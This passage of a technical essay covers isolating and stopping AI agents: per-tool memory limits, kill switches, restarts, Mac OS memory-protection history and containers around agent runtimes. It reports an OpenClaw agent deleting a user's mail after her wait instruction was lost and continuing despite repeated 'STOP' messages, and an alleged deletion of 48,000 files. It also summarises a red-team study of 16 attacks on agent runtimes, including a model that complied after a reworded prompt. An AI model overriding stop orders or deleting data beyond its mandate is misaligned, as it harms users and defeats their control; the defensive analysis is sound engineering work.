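The limits are hard to choose because agents' memory use is uneven. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured Claude Code on 144 runs of software engineering tasks, 111 with the model GLM-4.7-Flash and 33 with Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent program itself used a steady 185 MB or so. When it called a tool, for instance to run a project's tests, memory use typically jumped to between 500 MB and 2 GB, often for only a second or two.

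In the most extreme task, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average of 264 MB. A hard limit at the peak would leave more than 90% of the memory idle most of the time, and a limit near the average would kill the agent the first time it ran the tests. On a machine with 128 GB, reserving 4 GB for each agent allows 32 agents, although 64 agents waiting for their models would need only about 12 GB. Processor time was much less of a problem, since agents used an average of 13% of one core with Haiku and 8% with GLM.

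Past memory use is a poor guide to future use. The number of exchanges with the model hardly predicted how much memory a task would need. In most tasks, the agent also ran the same tests three or more times in a row, in one case 56 times, and memory sometimes built up from one attempt to the next.

Zheng and colleagues therefore set limits for each tool call instead of each agent. Their prototype, AgentCgroup, puts every shell command into its own control group inside the agent's group, so a test run can have a much higher limit than a file listing. When memory runs short, AgentCgroup slows the less important groups and then freezes them. If it has to kill a command, it adds a plain-language message to the command's output, such as a suggestion to run fewer tests, so the agent can try again in a different way.

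To test the prototype, the researchers replayed recordings of three agents' memory use at 50 times normal speed. Together the agents needed about 1,233 MB but were limited to 1,100 MB. The kernel killed one agent when AgentCgroup was not in use, while all three finished with it, though the high-priority agent took 2.8% longer. In a second test with 1,300 MB, AgentCgroup cut the 95th-percentile delay for the high-priority agent's memory requests from 71 to 50 milliseconds.

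These results are encouraging, but the test was very small. A recording can't react to a message, so the test doesn't show whether a real agent would choose a lighter approach. Freezing a process stops it from taking more memory but doesn't release what it already has. Removing one shortage can also reveal another, as when Cursor limited its agents' memory and the disk became the bottleneck.

### Asking an agent to stop

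In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. According to her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the runtime shortens older parts of the context to make room. Her instruction to wait was lost in the process, and the agent started deleting emails.

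Yue messaged the agent from her phone at 6:00 pm to ask what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands to delete mail. She then ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes there.

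How much mail she lost is unclear. The Tom's Hardware headline is *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent reportedly attempted to delete emails.

OpenClaw's *Steering queue* helps explain why her messages may have had no effect. Its current version lists four settings for an ordinary message that arrives while the agent is busy:

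| Setting | What happens to the message |
| --- | --- |
| Steer | The model receives it before its next call, once the current tool calls have finished |
| Followup | It waits until the run has ended |
| Collect | It waits until the run has ended, and the agent then reads it together with other waiting messages |
| Interrupt | The runtime aborts the run and starts on the message |

Steer is now the default, but an older copy of the documentation in openskynet, a project based on OpenClaw, lists collect as the default. It isn't clear which setting Yue's agent had. With collect, her messages would have waited until the agent had finished deleting. With steer, the model would have read them between commands, but it could still have ignored them. If a single command had deleted everything in a loop, the messages would have arrived too late even with steer, because OpenClaw doesn't interrupt a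 tool call that is already running.

A stop message in an agent's queue is a request, like an event waiting for a Mac application. It works only if the runtime delivers it and the model follows it, and the model is far from certain to follow it when the rest of the context is about another task, such as clearing out old mail.

OpenClaw's runtime can also end a run without involving the model, which it does when a message consists entirely of a listed phrase. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told Yue a plain "stop" was one of these phrases. In version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after her post, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". The list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now includes "stop don't do anything", so any of Yue's three orders would trigger an abort today.

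This makes the abort easier to trigger, but it still works only with a list of phrases. "Stop, those are my tax letters" isn't on the list, so the runtime would treat it as an ordinary message. The abort also needs a working runtime, and a blocked event loop could not process it. Nor does the abort cover programs that the agent has started in the background. To end one of these, OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to run a kill command, which is little use if the agent is misbehaving.

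### Ending the process

A user can end an agent's process without cooperation from the model or the runtime. On macOS and Linux, the user can first send a termination request, which gives the program time to save its work, but the program can ignore it. The user can then force the process to end, and the program cannot prevent this. The kernel stops running the process and takes back its memory. Unlike a forced quit on Mac OS 9, this rarely leaves other programs' memory damaged.

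Killing an agent's own process may not stop all of its work, though, because a script it started can go on deleting files. Linux can kill an entire control group, including any processes that are just starting, so a runtime that keeps an agent and its tools in one group can stop them together. Desktop tools also have separate commands for stopping different parts of an agent's work. According to GitHub, pressing Escape in its Copilot command-line agent may only refuse a single request or clear waiting prompts, while Control-C stops everything at once. In Claude Code, Control-C cancels the current work, and Anthropic lists a separate key combination that kills all background subagents.

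Ending processes on one computer doesn't stop work that the agent has already handed to another. If the agent has asked a mail service to delete 5,000 messages in a single request, the service will keep deleting them. The user can still withdraw the agent's access to the account, which blocks new requests wherever the agent is running. Doing this from a phone might have been quicker for Yue than running to the Mac mini.

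People are often too slow to stop an agent before it does damage. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted a developer's files at that rate, about 466 a second. A developer who noticed after ten seconds would already have lost more than 4,600 files.

The runtime needs limits that apply without anyone watching. In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) tested an external stop switch with a cap on the number of steps, a ceiling on spending, a pause for human approval and a check for repeated loops. He recommends that such controls fail closed, meaning that an agent stops if it can't reach the control. Caps on steps and spending are good at catching an agent that keeps repeating itself, but they do less against a single destructive command, because it counts as one step and costs almost nothing.

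Capping an agent's steps may do little harm to its results. When Geng and Neubig raised a single agent's limit from 100 steps to 200, its scores barely improved and sometimes fell. Time limits are harder to choose. Zheng and colleagues ran the same task three times, and it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds. A five-minute limit would have cut off the first run, although nothing was wrong with it. Whatever the limit, a separate process should enforce it, since a timer inside a blocked event loop can't fire.

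### Restarts and what they leave behind

A supervisor, like the one LiveKit uses for voice agents, can replace a failed agent automatically. Cursor's system had to tolerate failures because, with hundreds of agents, at least one was likely to be failing at any time.

Zheng and colleagues argue that killing and restarting an agent is slow and loses its context. Starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of a task's total time, and the second attempt could take an entirely different path. A runtime can preserve the context by writing it to disk after every step, although Zheng and colleagues say it can't be saved. The assistant in *KISS Sorcar* keeps the state of its unfinished worktrees in Git and finds them again when it restarts.

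When an agent's progress is saved, a restart can undo a user's decision to stop it. OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) describe a feature that automatically resumes interrupted tasks, which is useful after a power cut. But if a user kills an agent because it is deleting mail, and the runtime or a supervisor restarts it with its old context, it may continue deleting mail. The stop has to be recorded outside the agent, and the supervisor has to check that record before restarting an agent. The supervisor should also stop retrying after a few attempts, because an agent that crashes at the same step every time will otherwise keep repeating all the steps before it.

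Repeating those steps is harmless if they only read files, but some of them may have sent something. Suppose an agent has to email 40 invoices, and the runtime records each one after sending it. If the process dies after the mail service accepts invoice 25 but before the runtime records it, the record ends at 24, and the customer gets invoice 25 again after the restart. If the runtime recorded each invoice before sending it, a crash between the two steps would mean that the customer never got the invoice.

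Some services solve this by accepting a unique number with each request and ignoring any request whose number they have already seen. Where a service doesn't accept such numbers, the programmer has to decide whether a repeated action or a missing one would do less harm. For announcements from scheduled jobs, OpenClaw (2026) risks a missing message rather than a repeated one. Its runtime records attempted deliveries separately from confirmed ones, and doesn't send its fallback summary if it has already attempted delivery.

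A restart doesn't undo anything in the customer's inbox or on the disk. If the agent was working in a worktree, the user can delete the worktree and lose nothing else. In an ordinary checkout, Git can restore files to the last commit, but not files it never tracked. Deleted mail usually stays in a trash folder for some weeks, unless the agent empties it. Nobody can reliably recall an email that has reached its recipient.

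A runtime can make more of an agent's actions recoverable by delaying them. It can hold outgoing mail for a few minutes and move files the agent deletes to a trash folder that the agent has no permission to empty. If the user ends the agent's process within those few minutes, they can still cancel the mail, provided that the program holding it runs separately from the agent and stops sending when the user tells it to.

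## How Apple added isolation, and what a sandbox around a whole agent runtime protects

Isolation limits how far damage can spread before someone stops the agent, but it is difficult to add to a system that people already use. Apple started work on a better-isolated Mac system in 1994 but did not release one that gave each new application its own memory until 2001. The main obstacle was the software its customers already owned.

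### Applications that relied on sharing

Sanchez (2000), in *The Challenges of Integrating the Unix and Mac OS Environments*, traces the difference between Unix and the Mac to the people who used them. The first Macintosh was for one person running one program. Unix computers were expensive, so many people shared each one, and they could not accept one person's program accidentally destroying another's work. Unix therefore got preemption and separate address spaces early.

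Apple couldn't simply copy the Unix arrangement later, because Mac applications had come to use the shared memory on purpose. *Mac OS 8 revealed* (Francis, 1996) reports that many of them read or changed each other's data. Suppose a drawing program keeps a picture at location 3,500,000 and sends that number to a page-layout program, which fetches the picture from there. This works if both programs share one address space. If each has its own, the layout program finds something else at that location, or nothing at all, so a program that worked before the change now prints garbage or crashes.

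Much of the system software also still depended on applications taking turns.

*Planning for Mac OS 8 Compatibility*, a 1996 article in Apple's magazine for programmers, acknowledges that customers expected their existing applications to run with few or no problems, but that a system that stayed compatible with all Macintosh software would have been slower and less stable.

### Copland's two kinds of program

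Apple worked on Copland from 1994 to 1996 and planned to sell it as Mac OS 8. In its design, programs with windows and menus, which Francis calls cooperative programs, would all share one address space, as before. Background programs without a display, called server programs, would each get their own.

A mail product might therefore consist of two programs, a cooperative one for reading and writing messages and a server that sent and received them. If a game mistakenly overwrote data in the shared space, the cooperative mail program might crash too, but the server would keep collecting mail. Apple planned to run some of its own services as server programs for the same reason, including the font service. No ordinary program could accidentally overwrite the kernel's data.

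Copland's design also included some protection inside the shared space. Programs' instructions would be in read-only memory, so a stray write could change another application's data but not its code. Guard pages, 4 KB blocks that no program could read or write, would surround each program's stack. If a stack grew into a guard page, the system would end the program before it damaged its neighbours. Mac OS 9's stack sniffer could detect such a collision only after it happened.

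Neither measure would have protected the letter in the earlier example, in which a statistics program overwrote part of a word processor's data. The program wrote to the middle of that data, not to a guard page, and every program in the shared space could write there. Apple's *Kernel and Operating System Services* (1995), a draft manual for Copland, shows that the old system heap and low-memory globals would also stay in the shared space for compatibility. An old application could still damage these, which the other applications in that space depended on.

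Cooperative programs would also have kept taking turns on Copland. An image editor that computed for 20 seconds without yielding would have frozen the word processor, just as it did on Mac OS 9. But the kernel could have interrupted the editor to run a server program, so mail would have kept arriving. The editor's programmer could also have avoided the freeze by moving the calculation to a preemptive task, as on Mac OS 9.

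Apple did give up compatibility in one area. Copland would not load old-style extensions, and an application could patch system routines only for itself. This would have stopped one bad extension from causing faults in every application, but users would have lost their extensions' features until developers rewrote the extensions.

Protection also slowed communication. Apple warned that communication between ordinary programs in different address spaces was the slowest kind, so developers had to decide which parts of a product were worth separating. Copland had a pool of memory that all programs could write to, meant for data that had to be visible everywhere. Apple advised using it sparingly because any program could corrupt it.

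Apple cancelled Copland in August 1996 after repeatedly missing its deadlines, so these documents show what Apple intended but not how well it would have worked. Francis describes the shared address space as temporary. Once old applications mattered less, Apple could give every application its own, and programs written for the new system would benefit automatically.

### Separate memory for each new application

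Apple bought NeXT in 1997 and used its Unix-based technology to build Mac OS X, which it released in 2001. Apple's *Kernel Architecture Overview* explains that the kernel gives each process its own address space and schedules processes preemptively, which Apple calls "enforcement of cooperation".

The statistics program's wrong address, 4,020,000, would now be a location in the program's own address space. If nothing is there, the system stops the program. If the program keeps data there, the write succeeds, and the program may later give a wrong answer. The letter is safe in both cases because memory protection always confines this kind of mistake to the program that made it, though it doesn't always make the mistake visible.

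Applications can still share memory on Mac OS X, but only if their programmers arrange it. *Re: Confusion* (Bumgarner, 2001), a message to a developers' mailing list, describes two ways to do this. An application can create an area of memory that others may read but not change, or it can send a message that lets two applications use the same memory until one of them alters it, when the system makes a separate copy. Apple warned developers that sharing memory would take more work on the new system, where the drawing program could no longer just send a number.

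Developers also had to convert their applications to get this protection. Apple gave them Carbon, a version of the old Mac programming routines for the new system, so they could adapt an application instead of starting again. *Carbon Overview* (Forstall, Wallace and colleagues, 2000) presented it to developers as a way to keep the work they had built on the old routines while gaining protected memory and preemptive multitasking. Carbon left out some of the old routines, including the PPC Toolbox, which programs had used to exchange data.

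Bumgarner found the gain in stability massive. On Mac OS 9 he couldn't run some combinations of applications without restarting, while on Mac OS X his web browser could crash all day without affecting anything else. His account is consistent with how memory protection works, but it is one developer's experience a few months after the release. It doesn't establish how much less often Macs crashed, or how much of the improvement came from memory protection rather than Apple's other changes.

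### Classic, the old system in one process

According to O'Reilly's *Mac OS 9, Mac OS X, and Classic*, Apple knew that developers would need time to convert their applications and didn't want to lock out older software in the meantime. It therefore built the Classic environment, which ran Mac OS 9 as a process within Mac OS X. O'Reilly's *The Classic Environment* describes Classic as using a nearly complete Mac OS 9 System Folder. Old applications ran inside Classic with the shared memory and system routines they relied on.

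Old applications were no safer inside Classic than before. McIntosh, Toporek and Stone (2003), in *Mac OS X in a Nutshell*, warn that a crash in one Classic application could bring down everything else running under Classic. New applications and Mac OS X itself ran outside the Classic process, so their memory was safe. An old application that did not yield the processor held up the other old applications, but the kernel could still take the processor away from Classic as a whole. The user could restart Classic without restarting the computer, though this closed every application in it.

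The next table shows whose memory a faulty program could accidentally damage under each design, excluding memory that programs chose to share.

| Faulty program | Mac OS 9 | Copland, as planned | Mac OS X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old application | All other applications and most of the system | Other cooperative programs and the old system data they used | Other applications in Classic, and Classic itself |
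| New application with windows | All other applications and most of the system | Other cooperative programs and the old system data they used | Only its own |
| Background program written for the new system | No equivalent | Only its own | Only its own |

How much protection an application got depended on how much work its developer was willing to do. Old applications needed little or no change to run on Copland or in Classic, but neither protected them from one another. Converting an application to Carbon gave it full memory protection.

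None of this protected documents on the disk. Sanchez explains that a Unix process has the same access to files as the user it runs for. A faulty program could therefore still overwrite a saved letter, whether or not the program ran in Classic.

### A container around OpenClaw

Nvidia released NemoClaw in March 2026. It runs OpenClaw, unmodified, inside a container, a group of processes that can access only part of the computer's files and network. NemoClaw prevents the agent from changing its own configuration, and a separate gateway filters the agent's network traffic and prevents the agent from accessing credentials.

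The motive for sandboxing a whole agent runtime is much like Apple's for Classic. Pirch and colleagues explain that adding security to an existing agent is difficult and error-prone, while users want the many features it already has. A wrapper leaves the agent unchanged and controls what it can access.

IronClaw is closer to the Carbon approach, because its developers rebuilt the runtime, writing a new core in the memory-safe language Rust with fewer features than OpenClaw. It also runs many of its tools in their own small sandboxes. A third alternative, Nanobot, relies on being small, with a core loop of fewer than 6,000 lines of code.

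Pirch and colleagues tried the same 16 attacks on OpenClaw and these three alternatives. Some attacks came from a person who could message the agent, and others from a malicious add-on skill. The researchers ran each runtime in its own virtual machine, which they reset to a saved state before every test so that one attack could not affect the next. They monitored files and network connections through the Linux kernel instead of relying on what the agent reported. They tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if it worked once.

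The table gives the number of successful attacks in each category. "n/a" marks attacks that didn't apply, usually because the runtime lacked the relevant feature.

| Category | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control over tools (2 attacks) | 2 | 0 (1 n/a) | 2 | 2 |
| Process isolation (5) | 5 | 3 (2 n/a) | 3 | 5 |
| Sandboxing (5) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Network filtering (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
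| Logging (2) | 2 | 1 (1 n/a) | 0 (1 n/a) | 2 |
| All (16) | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Because NemoClaw contains OpenClaw, comparing those two columns is close to a before-and-after test of the wrapper, although the researchers used different messaging services for the two. The wrapper stopped five attacks, four of them in the sandboxing category, which covers the agent's own code and settings, its instructions, and secrets stored on the computer. The one sandboxing attack that still worked exposed the agent's instructions, which Pirch and colleagues attribute to a minor mistake in the sandbox.

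The wrapper stopped none of the five process-isolation attacks. Despite their name, these attacks test whether a runtime keeps its users and skills apart, not whether they have separate operating-system processes. NemoClaw keeps all users' conversations and skills' files in the same container, and OpenClaw can reach all of them, so one user can attack another without crossing the container's boundary. Old Mac applications could damage each other in Classic for the same reason.

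IronClaw's sandboxes around individual tools didn't separate users either, and all three process-isolation attacks that applied to it succeeded. Nanobot stopped two of the five.

NemoClaw was the only runtime that stopped the agent from fetching arbitrary web pages, but it still let the agent message people it had no reason to contact. The agent needs its messaging service for ordinary work, so NemoClaw's filter has to allow that connection. A filter that checks only which service the agent is using can't block unwanted messages without also blocking replies.

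### Accidents inside and outside the container

Pirch and colleagues tested attacks, but a container separates the same programs when a failure is accidental. If one agent blocks the event loop or uses up the process's memory, the other agents in that OpenClaw process still stop. The user's programs outside the container keep running, provided the container has a memory limit.

A container can also limit damage to files. When Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files, a container holding only a copy of one project would have kept the agent from reaching the developer's other files. The agent could still have deleted everything in that copy.

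But a container would not have saved Summer Yue's email. She had given the agent access to her mailbox, which it needed for the task, and the messages were on a mail server outside the container. A container that let the agent reach that server would also have let through its requests to delete messages. Stopping them would have taken a rule about what the agent could do with the mailbox, such as allowing it to read and label messages but not delete them.

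Contamination can also happen entirely inside the container. If the hospital agent and its shared store are both inside, one user's definition of "last year" still reaches another user. If the store is outside, the agent must still be allowed to read it, so the definition can spread the same way.

### How much the attack counts can show

The choice of model affected the results more than the main table suggests. Pirch and colleagues ran all the main tests with Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, and then repeated them on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three others:

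| Model | Successful attacks on OpenClaw | Successful attacks on IronClaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 7, one after a change to the prompt |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 6 |

They conclude that the choice of model makes little difference to a substantial part of the attacks. That is fair for IronClaw, but for OpenClaw the number of successful attacks fell from 16 to 5. With GPT-5.5, all five sandboxing attacks failed on OpenClaw without any wrapper, a better result than NemoClaw's with Qwen, but two of the five process-isolation attacks still succeeded.

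The OpenClaw figures for the other models are probably too low, because the researchers didn't adapt their prompts to each model. In one IronClaw test, Gemini 2.5 Pro first refused and then complied after a simple change to the prompt. In a container, if the agent has no permission to change a file, the write fails whatever the model outputs. The wrapper's advantage therefore probably matters most against a persistent attacker, but the researchers tested NemoClaw with only one model, so their results can't confirm this.

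Counting an attack as successful after at least one success in three trials also obscures how reliably it works. An attack that works one time in five has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three trials (1 − 0.8³), so it was about equally likely to be counted as a success or a failure. One success in five is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. The table is a reasonable guide to which protections were missing, but not to how often an attack would work.

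The researchers used each project's default settings wherever possible, but turned on Nanobot's sandbox, as its developers recommend. OpenClaw's optional sandbox stayed off, so its five failures in that category reflect its defaults more than what a careful owner could achieve. Pirch and colleagues argue that a typical user doesn't know enough to choose stricter settings, and that a system should be safe without them. They also note that the 16 attacks aren't exhaustive, so a runtime that stopped all of them could still be insecure. The OpenClaw version they tested dates from April 2026, and they reported the weaknesses to all four developers, who may have fixed some of them since.

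Nvidia's container surrounds a whole Gateway, which OpenClaw treats as a single trust boundary, so the process-isolation result is less surprising. Five colleagues who want to keep their conversations private from each other would still need five Gateways, no matter how well built the container around a shared Gateway is.

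## A separate process, container or virtual machine for each agent

A container around a whole runtime doesn't protect the agents inside it from one another. For that, a developer has to put each agent in its own process, operating-system sandbox, container or virtual machine. Each option in this list leaves the agents sharing less than the one before, and usually takes more resources to start.

When the ten report-writing agents from the earlier example shared one process, a slow download by one held up the other nine, and one agent could terminate all ten by using too much memory.

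### One process per agent

If each agent has its own process, the slow download delays only the agent that requested it, because the operating system can still run the other nine. A crash in native code ends only the agent that crashed. Each agent also has its own global variables, environment variables, current directory and library functions, so a tool that changes these can't affect the other agents. If each process has a memory limit, the operating system ends only the agent that exceeds it.

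The ten processes still use the same disk and network, normally with the same user's permissions. One agent can overwrite another's report, and two agents can't both start a server on the same port.

Processes start quickly. *Nanvix* (Segarra, Penna and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small Linux web server took 3.3 milliseconds to start and answer its first request. The main drawback is memory use, because each process holds the working data of its own runtime. Zheng and colleagues measured 185 MB for Claude Code, so ten such agents would take about 1.9 GB before calling any tools.

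In Ke's Quine, which works this way, each agent uses the channels that any Unix program has:

| Channel | What it carries |
| --- | --- |
| Command-line arguments | The agent's instructions, which stay fixed while it runs |
| Standard input | The material to work on |
| Standard output | The finished result |
| Standard error | Warnings and progress reports |
| Exit status | 0 for success, another number for failure |

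Developers can therefore connect agents as they would ordinary commands. In one of Ke's examples, the first agent reads a list of code changes and identifies the components they affect, the second assesses the risk of each change, and the third writes a checklist for the reviewer. Each agent has its own context and gets only the previous agent's output.

An agent also runs shell commands, and their output could get mixed up with its result. Quine avoids this by sending command output back to the model and the result through a separate numbered channel. If one agent searches 50 files before passing its answer to another, the second agent gets only the answer.

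Quine puts the instructions in the system prompt, the part of the context that models learn to prioritize, and keeps the material out of it. A code comment containing "approve everything" therefore arrives as material rather than as an instruction. The model may still obey it, and Ke doesn't claim that the separation guarantees complete security. The separation also can't correct honest mistakes. If the first agent overlooks a component, the checklist will probably omit it too.

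An agent whose context is nearly full can replace itself with a fresh copy. The new copy keeps the same instructions and process ID, continues reading its input from the same place, and starts with an empty context. Anything else it needs must be in environment variables or files. The restart also clears out old mistakes, unless the agent has written them into its notes.

Ke tried this design on two kinds of task. In the first, an agent had eight turns to search 1,000 files for one that contained something other than random text. The agent looked at the folder structure and started ten more agents, each with its own part of the collection. Some of those started another 25 between them, for a total of 36 sessions across three levels. Ke describes how the agents divided the work but doesn't say whether they found the file.

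The other task was to find a particular passage in conversations of 4,000 to 279,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Quine used about 12 fresh copies for the longest one. It succeeded on all eight samples, while a model given the full text at once failed on five. However, Ke's breakdown of those failures adds up to six.

Ke calls these runs feasibility demonstrations, not benchmarks, and they shouldn't count as more than that. Ke didn't run the same tasks with agents in a shared process, and a framework that read the text in portions might have done just as well. The runs also didn't test isolation, such as by crashing one agent to see whether the others continued. The search does show why a system like this needs a limit on processes, since there would have been 111 sessions if each of the ten agents had started ten more.

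### Sandboxes and containers on a shared kernel

In an operating-system sandbox, the kernel checks a process's requests against a list of files, network addresses and operations. With a suitable list, each of the ten agents can write only to its own folder, so none can overwrite another's report.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox of this type for Linux. The kernel enforces rules that a developer can write in advance, such as which folders an agent may read. A supervisor program handles decisions that depend on what the agent is doing, such as which web address it is contacting. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. It needs no separate copy of the system's files, so it should use little extra memory, though Wang and Zheng don't report a figure.

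Wang and Zheng, one of whom works for the company behind Sandlock, tested ten cases of allowed and forbidden behaviour and got the intended result in all ten. Their memory limit intercepts a program's requests for memory. They consider this enough for accidental overuse, but recommend Linux control groups against a program that tries to exhaust memory on purpose.

Sandlock can also split a task into stages with different permissions, so that one stage can read a private file but has no network access, and the next has network access but can't read the file. Wang and Zheng point out that Sandlock doesn't check what the stages send each other. The first stage can still pass on private data or a misleading sentence, as agents in a Quine pipeline can.

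According to *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), the built-in sandboxes of the best-known coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, don't give the agent a separate kernel. Prasakis also surveyed 68 coding-agent users and found that fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox. He recruited them largely through his own contacts and university, and he treats the result as anecdotal.

**Containers.** Agents in separate containers also have their own system files, lists of processes and, usually, network ports. Each of the ten agents can start a test server on port 8000 and install its own version of the same library. A container's files come from an image, a stored package of the programs and libraries it needs.

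The low-level program runc took about 65 milliseconds to create a container in *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026). Docker, a popular tool built on runc, also sets up images and networks, and took about a quarter of a second on Wang and Zheng's workstation. A container needs little memory beyond what its programs use, because it has no kernel of its own.

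The shared kernel is also the main weakness of containers. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running agents in small virtual machines, notes that a kernel bug affecting one container affects all of them.

An agent can trigger such a bug by accident. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One agent ran grep, a common text-search command, on every folder in its container. The search reached a special file where Linux reports on its memory, and reading that file triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. In a similar case, an agent was supposed to run attack commands against a separate practice machine but ran them in its own container and crashed its own kernel.

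When a kernel crashes, every container on it stops, much as one application could bring down all of Mac OS 9. Such crashes are much rarer now because an agent has to trigger a bug in the kernel to cause one. DeepSeek runs its containers inside larger virtual machines, so they don't share the physical machine's kernel. It also keeps different users' containers apart to limit the effects of kernel faults, although fewer containers then fit on each machine.

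gVisor, a sandbox from Google, places a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between a container and the real one. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20 to 40% to the time for reading files in sequence. The paper considers this acceptable because each call to a model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. That is reasonable for an agent that mostly talks to a model, but coding agents do more work locally. In the tasks that Zheng and colleagues measured, tool calls took 13 to 24% of the total time, and gVisor would slow down those that read many files.

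### A kernel for each agent

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a search that crashes the kernel stops only the agent that ran it. Microvirtual machines, or microVMs, save time and memory by simulating only a few devices. A well-known example is Firecracker, which Amazon uses to run its cloud customers' code. Agents in separate microVMs still compete for processor time, and a fault in the physical machine they share or in the software that runs the microVMs can affect them all.

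Two groups each timed the startup of several isolation boundaries on a single machine. Segarra and colleagues measured the time until a small web server answered its first request. In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Moore and Zenla (2025) measured the full startup time of a container whose image was already on disk. Moore and Zenla work for Edera, which sells a competing product.

| What starts | Segarra and colleagues | Moore and Zenla |
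| --- | --- | --- |
| Linux process | 3 ms | Not tested |
| Docker container | Not tested | 572 ms |
| Container with gVisor | 161 ms | 684 ms |
| Firecracker microVM | 1,055 ms | 2,422 ms |
| Firecracker microVM, from a snapshot | 69 ms | Not tested |

The columns measure different things on different computers, so figures can be compared only within a column. Even those comparisons depend on the setup, since Docker took only about 380 milliseconds when Moore and Zenla started the same computer with Edera's software underneath.

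A snapshot is a saved copy of a running virtual machine's memory, and restoring one avoids booting the kernel again. *Readie* (2026) extends the idea to code sandboxes for agents by storing snapshots with the libraries that scripts often need already loaded.

Snapshots can weaken the boundary between agents if developers use them carelessly. Segarra and colleagues explain that a snapshot used for several customers must contain none of their code, and that each restored machine must reseed its random number generator. Without reseeding, two agents started from the same snapshot could generate the same password. *Readie* also warns against letting different requests share live data in memory, which would recreate the problem of agents sharing one process.

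Huang and colleagues report stable operation with at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine. DeepSeek's machines have about 1.6 TB of memory on average, which leaves at most about 0.5 GB per container or 2 GB per microVM. Part of the difference is waste, because a microVM often keeps its own copy of file data that the host has already stored, and doesn't automatically return memory it has finished with. Letting microVMs share one copy of the file data cut peak memory use by 40%.

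The ratio is worse for very small programs. Segarra and colleagues fitted about 3.5 times as many plain processes as minimal virtual machines into 1 GB, and adding even a tiny operating system reduced the number of virtual machines by a similar factor. But their test program was a web server that did almost nothing, so the boundary accounted for most of the memory. A coding agent uses far more memory for its own work, so the boundary would take up a much smaller share.

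For coding agents, preparing the image can take far longer than starting the container or virtual machine. Zheng and colleagues found that start-up took at least two and a half minutes of an eight-minute task, most of it spent preparing images of 2.9 to 17.3 GB. By Moore and Zenla's figures, switching from microVMs to containers would have saved about two seconds.

Loading less data saves much more time. Huang and colleagues found that agents' containers read only 4 to 13% of the data in their images. When DSec fetched data only as the containers needed it, a batch of 8,192 containers finished in about 35 minutes instead of more than an hour.

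The type of boundary matters more if every command gets a new one. Wang and Zheng note that an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. At 30 commands a minute, Sandlock would take about 0.2 seconds of that minute and Docker about 17 seconds, based on Moore and Zenla's figure. Booting a Firecracker microVM for each command would take 73 seconds, so the agent could not keep that pace. It is therefore sensible to use a container or microVM for the whole session, with a light sandbox around each command inside it.

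This table shows which of the earlier failures each boundary contains. It assumes that agents have separate folders wherever the boundary can enforce them.

| Failure | Process | Sandbox | Container | Virtual machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent crashes or blocks its event loop | Contained | Contained | Contained | Contained |
| An agent uses too much memory | Contained if there is a limit | Contained if there is a limit | Contained if there is a limit | Contained |
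| An agent overwrites another's file | Spreads | Contained | Contained | Contained |
| A command crashes the kernel | Spreads | Spreads | Spreads | Contained |
| An agent saves a misleading note in a shared store | Spreads | Spreads | Spreads | Spreads |

### Isolation inside one process

A language runtime can also separate agents within one operating-system process. Erlang, a language Ericsson developed in the 1980s for telephone exchanges, has its own lightweight processes, and one program can run hundreds of thousands of them. Each has a separate heap, and the runtime normally copies messages between them. In the earlier travel-planning example, the flight agent could subtract 400 euros from its copy of the budget without changing the figure the hotel agent reads.

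Erlang's scheduler also counts each process's function calls and switches to another process after a few thousand, so an agent sorting a huge table can't hold up the rest. If one process fails, the others continue, and a supervisor can restart the failed one. But these guarantees cover only Erlang code. Native code can still block a scheduler thread or crash the whole program. One process can also use up the memory available to all of them unless the programmer sets a limit.

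Singularity, an experimental operating system from Microsoft Research, could run all its programs in one address space without hardware memory protection, as Mac OS 9 did. It was much safer because it accepted only programs that had passed an automatic check proving they could not reach other programs' memory.

Singularity could also run with hardware protection switched on, which let the researchers compare it with software isolation. In *Deconstructing Process Isolation* (2006), Aiken and colleagues reported that hardware isolation reduced performance on their benchmarks by up to 25 to 33%, and software isolation by less than 5%. They still valued hardware protection as a second defence in case the software checks had a flaw. The slowdown matters less for AI agents, which spend much of their time waiting for a model.

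WebAssembly, a compact format for compiled programs, applies a similar idea to individual tools. A WebAssembly runtime gives each program its own block of memory and stops any access outside it. The program can call only the outside functions that the runtime supplies. A currency converter might get a function for fetching exchange rates but none for opening files. If a bug makes the converter write to the wrong address, it can damage its own data but not the agent's.

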